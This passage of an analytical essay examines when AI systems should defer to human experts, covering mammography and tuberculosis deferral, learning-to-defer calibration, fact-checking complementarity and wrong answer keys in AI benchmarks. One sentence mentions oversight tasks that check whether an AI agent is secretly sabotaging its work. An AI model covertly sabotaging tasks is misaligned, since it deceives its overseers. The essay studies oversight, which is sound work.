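| Tuberculosis X-rays, third AI product | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
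| Tuberculosis X-rays, fifth AI product | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

The UK test used records from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. With CoDoC deferring to double reading, human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7 and recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000. The specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by about 20%, less than the 25% in the headline claim. CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading did, but not necessarily the same ones, and it missed the cancer in nearly a third of the 414 women. Dvijotham and Cemgil's statement that it reduced false positives "without missing any true positives" is therefore misleading.

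Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of that reader's time. This claim seems to depend on a statistical test that counts a loss of up to five points of sensitivity as no loss. The difference was 3.2 points, or about 13 of the 414 cancers.

The New York result is less certain than it looks because the test set included only about 30 cancers, and the researchers counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Women whom the radiologist did not recall would rarely have had a biopsy that soon, so most cancers the radiologist missed would not have counted. This verification bias probably explains much of the gap between a sensitivity of 96.7% in New York and 62.7% for the first reader in the UK, where the researchers followed women for over three years. A system that learns from such records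 will overestimate the radiologist and defer too often.

In the tuberculosis test, CoDoC helped with three of five commercial products but not with the two strongest. The researchers then checked whether any rule based on the AI's score could have helped with those two. They let the system choose up to ten separate bands of scores for deferral and trained it on the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage. It still barely improved on the two products. Radiologists may still have been better than the AI on some X-rays, but the score could not be used to identify those X-rays in advance. Two X-rays with the same score can look very different, and a radiologist may be better on only one of them.

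CoDoC also sent more women over 70 to the radiologist, although it had no information about age. The AI raised too many false alarms in that group, and CoDoC apparently deferred more of these cases because the AI's scores often fell in the uncertain range. Deferral made up for much of the AI's weaker performance in the group but didn't do better than the radiologist alone.

All these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil said in 2023 that they were working with outside partners to evaluate CoDoC further. The November 2026 survey *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* still describes CoDoC by its breast cancer and tuberculosis tests. It also describes a later system by Strong and colleagues, in which a language model hands uncertain diagnoses to a clinician with a written summary of the main reasons for and against. The summary may save the clinician time, but a clinician who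 disagrees after reading it is overriding the model.

### Training a model to defer

CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, but Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases the expert finds difficult. They give an example with two groups of patients and a model simple enough to learn only one of them well. If the developers train the model first, it will compromise between the groups and do badly on both. If they train it together with the deferral rule, it can specialize in the group the expert gets wrong, and the rule can send the other group to the expert.

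Such a model's disagreements with the expert are harder to interpret. Its developers may have allowed it to be inaccurate on the cases it hands over, so contradicting the expert on those cases is weak evidence of a fault. Disagreements on the cases it keeps would be much more informative, but in normal use no expert reviews those cases.

Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A network that sorts skin lesions into seven types, for instance, would have eight outputs. A function called softmax makes all the outputs positive and makes them add up to 1. In training, the network tries to reduce this loss:

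loss = −log(output for the correct answer) − *e* × log(output for "defer")

Here *e* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Training therefore always favors a higher output for the correct answer, and it also favors a higher output for "defer" when the expert was right. The trained network defers if "defer" has the largest output.

Over many similar cases, the correct answers carry a total weight of 1 and "defer" carries a weight of *h*, the expert's accuracy. The loss is lowest when the outputs are in proportion to these weights. If *p* is the output for "defer", then:

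*p* = *h* / (1 + *h*), and so *h* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The ordinary answers shrink by the same factor, 1 + *h*, so "defer" has the largest output exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a network that perfectly minimizes this loss makes the best possible choice in every case.

### An expert who is right 150% of the time

For a perfect expert, *p* should be 0.5, but softmax allows higher values. If *p* is 0.6, the formula gives 150% as the expert's accuracy.

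The choice between model and expert can still be correct. Suppose there are two possible answers, with true probabilities of 75% and 25%, and an expert who is right 95% of the time. The ideal outputs are about 0.38 and 0.13 for the answers and 0.49 for "defer". A real network might instead give 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. It still defers, which is right because the expert's 95% is higher than the 75% for the likelier answer. It also has the right probabilities for the two answers, since 0.3 and 0.1 are in the same three-to-one ratio as 75% and 25%. Only its estimate of the expert's accuracy is meaningless. This does no harm if the system only has to choose between model and expert, but a hospital couldn't use the estimate to decide whether the expert is better by enough to justify the cost, or to warn anyone how likely the expert is to be wrong.

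Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, measured how often a network's implied estimate of the expert's chance of being right exceeds 100%. They used small photographs in ten categories and a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the others. The estimate exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. Rounding these estimates down to 100% does not solve the problem, because the expert is never more than 75% accurate.

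Their solution is to replace softmax with a set of separate yes/no questions. The network estimates the probability that the answer is a frog, that it is a truck, and so on, and also the probability that the expert is right. Each output lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. If training is perfect, the method makes the same choices as the original one, and in their tests it was about as accurate or better. The disadvantage is that the probabilities for the ordinary answers no longer add up to 1, so only the top one is useful.

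Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that softmax was not the real cause. They proved that any loss of this general type will produce impossible accuracies if it treats "defer" as interchangeable with the other answers. The ordinary answers compete, since only one can be correct, but the expert can be right whatever the correct answer is. Their asymmetric softmax therefore makes the ordinary answers add up to 1 among themselves and calculates the expert's accuracy separately:

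*h* = D / (S − M)

D is the raw positive score for "defer", S is the sum of all the raw scores, and M is the largest score among the ordinary answers. Ordinary softmax turns raw scores of 3, 1 and 6 into 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The same scores now give 75% and 25% for the two answers and 6/7, or 86%, for the expert. The expert's probability cannot exceed 100%, and it is higher than the top answer's exactly when D is higher than M.

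The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each method's estimate of expert accuracy and the actual accuracy. The researchers lowered estimates above 100% to 100% before calculating the gap.

| Task and expert | "Defer" as an extra answer | Yes/no questions | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten categories, simulated expert (Verma and Nalisnick) | 7.6 | 3.0 | not tested |
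| 100 categories, simulated expert right 94% of the time on 60 of them | 11.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 100 categories, simulated expert right 75% of the time on 60 of them | 18.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Hate speech, human annotations | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Noisy photographs, human annotations | 22.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 |

The last four rows come from Cao and colleagues. In the third row, the original method sent 40% of the images to the expert and got 24.1% wrong overall, while asymmetric softmax sent only 7% and got 22.5% wrong. Overestimating the expert therefore wasted the expert's time without making the system more accurate. The result for noisy photographs is the most worrying, because a good estimate matters most in difficult cases and even the best method was off by eight points on average. Errors for particular kinds of case could be larger than that average.

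### Choosing among several experts

A hospital may want to choose among several radiologists, or between a radiologist and a larger model. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) covers the general problem of choosing among experts who differ in accuracy and cost. One use is to pass a small language model's uncertain answers to a bigger one. This is cheaper than asking a person, but the second opinion is less independent because language models tend to share errors.

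With several experts, the flaw in the original method spreads from one expert's estimate to the others. If each expert has a separate "defer" output under ordinary softmax, an expert's estimated accuracy is that expert's output divided by what remains after subtracting all the "defer" outputs from 1. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time. The ideal outputs are 0.31 for each, which leaves 0.38 for the ordinary answers. If the network wrongly raises the first expert's output to 0.45 at the expense of the ordinary answers, only 0.24 is left. The estimate for the first expert becomes 186%, and the estimate for the second rises from 80% to 127%, even though the second expert's output hasn't changed.

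The network ranks the two experts only by their outputs, so it can still pick the better one if the order is right. But a manager who compares the estimates with each expert's fees would be using two wrong numbers. Separate yes/no questions avoid this, because a mistake about one expert doesn't affect the calculation for another.

### Confident errors after a shift

A better-calibrated estimate of the expert's accuracy does not help when the model's own confidence is wrong. Suppose a clinic buys a new scanner, and on some of its images the model has 97% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.1, the model answers, because 97% is above the 90% limit. A deferral system with an expert who is right 85% of the time also keeps these cases, because 97% is more than 85%. The model makes 40 errors in every 100 of these cases, while the expert would make 15, and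 neither rule gives any warning. Only an expert who looks at the images anyway can find the problem.

A system like CoDoC learns what each score means from past outcomes, so it can adapt to a new setting only after somebody has collected outcomes there. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from a US screening center that were not in the AI's training data. The AI alone did noticeably worse than it had in the UK. The researchers refitted CoDoC's deferral rule to 8,783 cases from the same US population, 139 of them cancers, and CoDoC then improved on both the AI and the radiologists, with specificity 3.2 points higher than the radiologists'. They could refit the rule because they knew the setting had changed, whereas a hospital that doesn't know will keep using the old one.

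Because radiologists in London were reading the same mammograms as Google's AI, Kelly and colleagues noticed that the AI was raising too many alarms. A deferral system using score thresholds from 2016 might have sent women with very high scores straight to recall, without a radiologist reading their mammograms. The hospital could then have compared the AI's readings with human ones only for women with scores in the middle band, and the fault would have been harder to see.

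Running several models and deferring to an expert when they disagree is only a partial solution, because the models can all agree on a case that divides people. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight vision models on two collections of images and compared them with human annotators. One collection contains 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by 51 people, and the other contains 3,572 faces, each labeled for emotion by up to ten people. On 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models agreed but the annotators were divided.

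These percentages exaggerate the danger because an image counted as divided if just one of the 51 annotators disagreed. If each person had slipped at random on just 2% of the photographs, all 51 would have agreed on only about 36% of them, almost exactly the observed share. People tended to confuse similar animals, such as deer and horses, so the slips weren't entirely random, but many of these photographs were probably not ambiguous in any useful sense. Most of the eight models were wrong on only eight of the 5,044 photographs in this group.

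The faces are a more serious case. Among the 1,195 that divided only the annotators, the models' answer differed from the annotators' majority on 103, or 9%. No rule based on disagreement between the models would have sent any of these to a person. Such a rule would still have been useful, because most of the models were wrong on 36% of the faces that divided both the models and the annotators. These faces accounted for 83% of all errors on faces that divided the annotators.

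However, the emotion counted as correct was only the majority vote of up to ten people, so some of the 103 errors may be on faces with no settled answer.

High confidence didn't single out the images people agreed on either. When Singh and Pakrashi kept only images on which the models' average confidence was above 95%, their measure of human disagreement fell by only about a quarter for the photographs and a third for the faces. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so this mismatch can occur without a distribution shift.

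### Sending people the cases they will dispute

Another approach is to predict where a person would disagree with the AI and ask for a human opinion only in those cases. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) found that this can be a poor use of people's time.

They studied reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality. The researchers then had a budget of a few human opinions per paper and tried to predict the average score that the reviewers had given. They show that under a simple linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

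value = (effect on the final score)² × (variation in human opinion that the AI's scores cannot predict)

This formula does not include the size of the disagreement. Suppose the AI always rates clarity 0.3 points higher than people do. The disagreement is large, but asking a person is unnecessary because subtracting 0.3 from the AI's rating gives the human rating. Now suppose the AI rates the originality of every paper at 0.7, while people's ratings are spread evenly among 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average disagreement is only 0.13, but a person's rating provides information that the AI's rating lacks.

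The results fit this reasoning. With two human opinions per paper, choosing the aspects with the most predicted disagreement gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than choosing by the formula. Choosing aspects at random was about as bad. These differences are large, given that the average error was about 0.70 with GPT-5-mini's aspect scores alone and 0.48 with human opinions on all ten aspects. The formula nearly always picked the same three aspects: originality, significance and whether the evidence supported the claims. A fixed list of those three did just as well.

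Much of the language model's disagreement with reviewers was predictable. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini directly for an overall score, its average error was 1.87 points on a ten-point scale. A statistical model trained on how GPT-5-mini's aspect scores related to past human scores reduced this error to 0.70, without using any human opinion on the new paper. When asked simply to accept or reject, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A yes/no recommendation from such a model is almost no help in choosing which papers a person should check. GPT-5-mini is a small, inexpensive model, and stronger ones may do better.

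Tan and colleagues wanted to predict reviewers' scores, which is a narrower goal than finding out whether a model is faulty, and they took the reviewers as the standard. They also used a language model to extract the human opinions from existing reviews, which probably makes the predictions look better than they would be in practice. Someone deciding whether to trust the model would learn something important from first discovering a constant gap of 0.3 points, but little from further examples of it.

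Another weakness of using predicted disagreement to find faults is that the prediction is based on past disputes, so it will direct people to kinds of error they already know about. It will miss a new fault, such as a confident error caused by a new scanner.

### Checking cases at random

Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random fraction of cases a full human review, partly because an AI's errors tend to repeat across cases. Random checks don't depend on the model's confidence or on anyone's idea of where it might fail, though most of them will find nothing.

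Suppose a clinic has 10,000 cases a month and its AI decides two thirds of them alone, roughly the share CoDoC would have decided in the UK. A new scanner causes 200 confident errors a month, all among the cases the AI decides alone. If experts independently read a random 5% of those cases, they would read about 335 and find about ten of the new errors. They would also disagree with the AI for ordinary reasons on perhaps 4% of the cases they read, or about 13. The clinic would therefore see about 23 disagreements instead of 13, an increase unlikely to occur by chance. If most of the extra disagreements came from the new scanner, the cause would be fairly clear within a month. With a 1% sample, experts would find only about two of the new errors a month, and the clinic might need most of a year to notice the change. If the new images misled the experts in the same way as the AI, no sample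 would be large enough to reveal the errors.

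## Checking facts with AI and human raters

Random checks like these need someone who can tell which answer is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a task where no biopsy or court record will ever confirm the answer. They had an AI and a large group of people separately check whether 1,918 sentences were factually accurate, then combined the two sets of answers.

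The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, copy relevant quotes, explain what they showed and give a verdict. The human raters were 475 people from the online platform Prolific, who did their own research without seeing the AI rater's answer. An average of five or six people rated each sentence, and the majority verdict counted. The reference labels were the majority vote of three other people trained in fact-checking.

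To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the AI may search for different things and reach a different verdict each time. They discarded runs with formatting faults, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave it became the confidence. If the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the AI's confidence is 61%. This measures consistency, and a model can repeat the same mistake 50 times, but on these sentences the confidence matched the AI's accuracy fairly well.

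Overall, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Using the human answer for those sentences and the AI's for the rest adds:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

That raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is better than either the AI or the human raters alone, a result called complementarity. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

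### What the AI's confidence says about a dispute

Jain and colleagues do not report who was right when people and the AI disagreed, so the estimates in this table are calculated from their accuracy figures, using the formula for the probability that the model is wrong given a disagreement. This calculation assumes that human and AI errors are independent within each group of sentences.

| | AI unsure (280 sentences) | AI confident (1,638 sentences) |
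|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 60.5% | 92% |
| Accuracy of human majority | 71.3% | 82% |
| Disputes in which the AI is wrong | 79 | 103 |
| Disputes in which people are wrong | 49 | 269 |
| Share of disputes in which the AI is wrong | 62% | 28% |

Given only the overall accuracies, the estimated chance that the AI is the one who is wrong would be 37% in every disagreement. If the AI's confidence is also known, the human raters are probably right when the AI is unsure and probably wrong when it is confident.

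Shared errors would move both percentages further from 50%. The study has enough data to estimate this effect for the unsure group. In a later round, individual raters working without help were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. This implies an error consistency (κ) of only about 0.10, which would raise the 62% to 63%. The study has no such figure for the confident group, but a κ of 0.2 would lower the 28% to 22%. The human majority's accuracy is a larger source of uncertainty. An appendix gives it as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would raise the 28% to 36%.

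Each dispute in the confident group is weaker evidence against the AI, but together these disputes contain more of its errors. The AI made about 125 of its 236 mistakes in this group, and by this estimate people would have corrected 103 of them. A system that asks people only about the 280 unsure sentences misses those corrections. Accepting every human answer in the confident group would be worse, because it would fix 103 mistakes but introduce 269. It would make more sense to send these 372 disputes to a trained fact-checker, who would find an AI error in more than one in four.

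### Showing people the AI's work

The researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They drew ten separate groups of about 72 people from the same pool and spread those who had taken part in the first round evenly among the groups. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences, which is lower than that of a majority vote. The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.

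| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Only the search results and quotes together produced a statistically significant improvement. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a genuine quote can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the reasoning and verdicts made people much more accurate when the AI was right but much less accurate when it was wrong. People also relied on the AI too much when they saw a verdict with a confidence score. The harm from a verdict alone fell just short of statistical significance. Raters who saw the AI argue both sides did no better than those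 without help, possibly because they skipped the long text. In another test, bonuses for accuracy did not stop people from following wrong verdicts.

The meaning of a disagreement also depends on what the raters were shown. Raters without help disagreed with the AI on about 42% of the sentences, and the AI was wrong in 58% of those disagreements. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts disagreed on only 26%, and the AI was wrong in 68% of those. Someone who still disagrees after reading the AI's case is more likely to have a good reason. But these raters caught only about 45% of the AI's errors, while those who worked alone caught 61.5%, and their agreement was slightly weaker evidence that the AI was right. Showing raters the quotes and search results made both agreement and disagreement more informative.

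### When the AI's own signals agree

Some systems could also show whether their different sources of information agree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw GPT-5.1's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

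They expected visible conflict to make people more careful, but it had no detectable effect. Visible agreement made people trust the AI more. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Overrides on these cars fell from about 31% of decisions to 21%, yet the AI was wrong in about 30% of overrides both with and without the display. A company that tracked overrides might mistake this increase in trust for an improvement in its model.

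In real systems, agreement between two signals may be related to accuracy, a link this experiment removed by design. However, both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The participants were ordinary car buyers who never learned whether they had been right, and professional appraisers might have made better use of the conflicts.

### Why the help stopped helping

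To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues gave the search results and quotes to a larger group that could include people from the earlier rounds. On the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about, the majority was now right 84.5% of the time. Combining these answers with the AI's answers on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% using the original unassisted raters.

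At least part of that gain probably came from practice. In a third round, people from the same pool worked without help and individually judged 74.1% of the unsure sentences correctly, up from 73.3% with quotes in the second round. The combined score was 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the quotes, so the quotes no longer made a measurable difference. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, lowered individual accuracy on these sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

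This is probably because experienced raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, which the quotes had made easier. The AI had not improved and was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so its verdicts were less useful to skilled raters and more likely to mislead them. Some of the raters' improvement may also have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

As human raters improve with practice, their disagreement with the AI becomes stronger evidence that it is wrong, even if the model stays the same. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1% in the third. If errors are independent, this rise lowers the disagreement rate on the unsure sentences only from 46% to 45%, but increases the share of those disagreements in which the AI is wrong from 57% to 65%. The disagreement rate alone would therefore barely show the change.

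### When people and AI do better together

Combinations like DeepMind's that beat both the humans alone and the AI alone are unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare studies that used different scales, it measured differences in *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

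The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, at −0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
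| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. When people chose among fixed options, as they do in fact-checking, the combination performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations did significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as text or images.

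DeepMind's AI was better than its raters overall, so on this evidence a gain was unlikely. The researchers got one by taking the decision about whom to trust away from the raters. In general, if a share *s* of cases goes to people, and *h* and *m* are the two sides' accuracies on those cases, then:

gain over the AI alone = *s* × (*h* − *m*)

The system therefore has to find a group of cases, large enough to matter, where people do better than the AI. When people rated every sentence with the AI's help, they did no better than the AI alone.

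Studies of newer models show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Studies that gave people and the AI different parts of a task tended to have better results, but those studies may differ in other ways. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

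Two follow-ups to the DeepMind study, which share one of its lead researchers, show how hard it is to find the cases worth sending to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on reasoning, factual questions and detecting deception. The AI was 19 points more accurate overall. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and sending the AI's least confident answers to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the deception tasks, which included checking whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its work, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence was therefore useless for interpreting disagreements on the questions where oversight matters most.

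*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement but did not improve accuracy on average. On 3,957 questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and a majority of three people 62.5%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so Sonnet was wrong in about 45% of the disputes where one side was right. Always choosing the correct side in those disputes would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better side alone. They had picked tasks on which models still made many mistakes, so people would probably have less to add in ordinary use.

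People with AI help were again worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Those who saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each, were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people without help. Overall accuracy was about the same, because people with help did better on the questions Sonnet had got right. People were not randomly assigned to get help, so some of the difference may have other causes.

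Overlapping knowledge may explain part of this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that when a person and an AI draw on much the same information, the AI's advice can make the person's decisions worse, because the person treats shared information as new evidence. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models make similar errors in forecasting, and that prompting models to take a contrary view or use other information did not reliably change this.

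### Whether the reference labels were right

Every accuracy figure from DeepMind's study depends on reference labels from trained fact-checkers. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but some of the 280 uncertain sentences may have no clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about, which suggests that the text or the instructions are often ambiguous. The raters the AI outperformed were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers would probably have been right more often when they disagreed with it.

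High confidence can also point to mistakes in the labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models judge whether 640 short texts were consistent with their sources, and averaged the probabilities the models gave. The models contradicted the existing human label on about 180 texts. Two experts then reviewed those texts without seeing either answer and found the human label was wrong in about 46% of them. Among those where the models' confidence was above 95%, the label was wrong in more than two thirds. The experts were two of the researchers, and they did not recheck the texts on which the models agreed with the label, so they would have missed any errors the models and the label shared.

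Some of the DeepMind AI's 125 confident "errors" may therefore be mistakes in the reference labels. In an estimated 103 cases, the majority of human raters agreed with the trained fact-checkers, a separate group who supplied the labels, which makes a labeling mistake less likely. In the other 22, the majority agreed with the AI, so those labels are the most worth checking again.

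## Test questions where the model and the answer key differ

DeepMind's reference labels each came from three fact-checkers. Many AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key, rely on fewer people, often one expert per question. Models are usually scored as if the key were always right, but recent audits show that this assumption can be far off.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

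*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote the questions and tried them on up to six leading models. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model's answer differed from the contributor's. A multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model gave the contributor's answer.

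This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong keys. If the key is right, the question survives only when the models are wrong. If the key is wrong, it survives whether the models are right or wrong, unless they make the same mistake as the contributor. Let *w* be the share of submitted questions with wrong keys, and *f* the chance that the models fail a question whose key is right. If every wrong key passes:

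share of wrong keys after the filter = *w* / [*w* + (1 − *w*)*f*]

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, 2,100 of the 13,000 would have wrong keys, or 16%. This is a rough illustration, since contributors could revise a question and try again. The share of wrong keys rises as models improve. If the models had failed only 5% of the questions with correct keys, wrong keys would have made up 38% of the questions that passed.

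Human reviewers then chose among the 13,000 questions, but they didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Contributors could win $5,000 for a question in the top 50 and $500 for one in the next 500, and any accepted question could earn them co-authorship. If six models contradict an answer, that is normally a reason to recheck it, but here a question was eligible only if they did. The grading could not expose a wrong key either, because Phan and colleagues told the language model grading the answers to compare each one with the key and not to solve the problem itself.

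### An audit and the makers' reply

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that it used its own agent, Crow, together with independent specialists. They found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

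Published research that contradicts an answer key doesn't prove that the key is wrong. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues replied that some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may not be able to check against published work. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. In several cases one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

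The makers also reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, using several experts per question and giving the question's author a chance to respond. By their count, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every answer that at least one expert disputed would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. An audit of 300 questions put the rate of disagreement for the whole public set at 15.4%, with a sampling error of about four points either way.

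Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from how much disagreement each side required before rejecting a key. Both sides had a stake in the result. The authors were defending their own answers, though they also knew the material best, and FutureHouse was showing what its agent, Crow, could do. Crow runs on a language model, so it could agree with other models because it makes the same mistakes. Even by the makers' count, experts dispute more than one in six keys in these subjects.

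Phan and colleagues promised a regularly updated version, and there is now also a smaller one, HLE-Diamond. *AI Model Evaluations*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes HLE-Diamond as a "refined and updated" set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and classes the original exam as a legacy test. A language model still checks whether each answer matches the key, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so any wrong keys that remain will count against models that answer correctly.

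### An audit with AI help

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Rechecking every answer is therefore slow, but AI has reduced the work needed. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had reviewed them.

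The corrected benchmark came out a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Errors were about as common in the 50 hardest problems (38%) as in the rest.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical". Every model scored higher on the new version, but the ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if errors in the key had caused about the same share of each model's correct answers to be marked wrong. A flawed key can therefore be good enough for comparing two models but a poor guide to whether a model is wrong on a particular problem. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on the main set. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, no model could have scored much above 58% on the old version without giving the same wrong answers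 as the key.

### What a review of disputes leaves hidden

Rechecking only the questions on which the model and the answer key differ saves effort. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, both among those with wrong keys and among the rest.

| Model's answer | Key right (900 questions) | Key wrong (100 questions) |
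|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 80 |
| Same mistake as the key | 0 | 5 |
| A different mistake | 180 | 15 |

The model matches the key on 725 questions, so it scores 72.5% although its true accuracy is 80%. A perfectly calibrated model would seem overconfident by 7.5 points. The model differs from the key on the other 275 questions. Of these, the model is right on 80 (29%), the key is right on 180, and both are wrong on 15.

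If experts review all 275 disputes without error, they will correct 95 keys. The model's score then rises to 80.5%, slightly above its true accuracy, because the five mistakes that the model shares with the key still count as correct. Reviewers would need to check about 330 of the 725 agreements at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one of these mistakes.

Five questions hardly matter, but a model that repeats more of the key's mistakes can outscore a better one. Suppose a second model does as well as the first where the key is right. Where the key is wrong, it answers only 50 questions correctly and repeats the key's mistake on 40. Its true accuracy is 77%, but it scores 76% before the review and 81% after, scoring higher than the first model both times.

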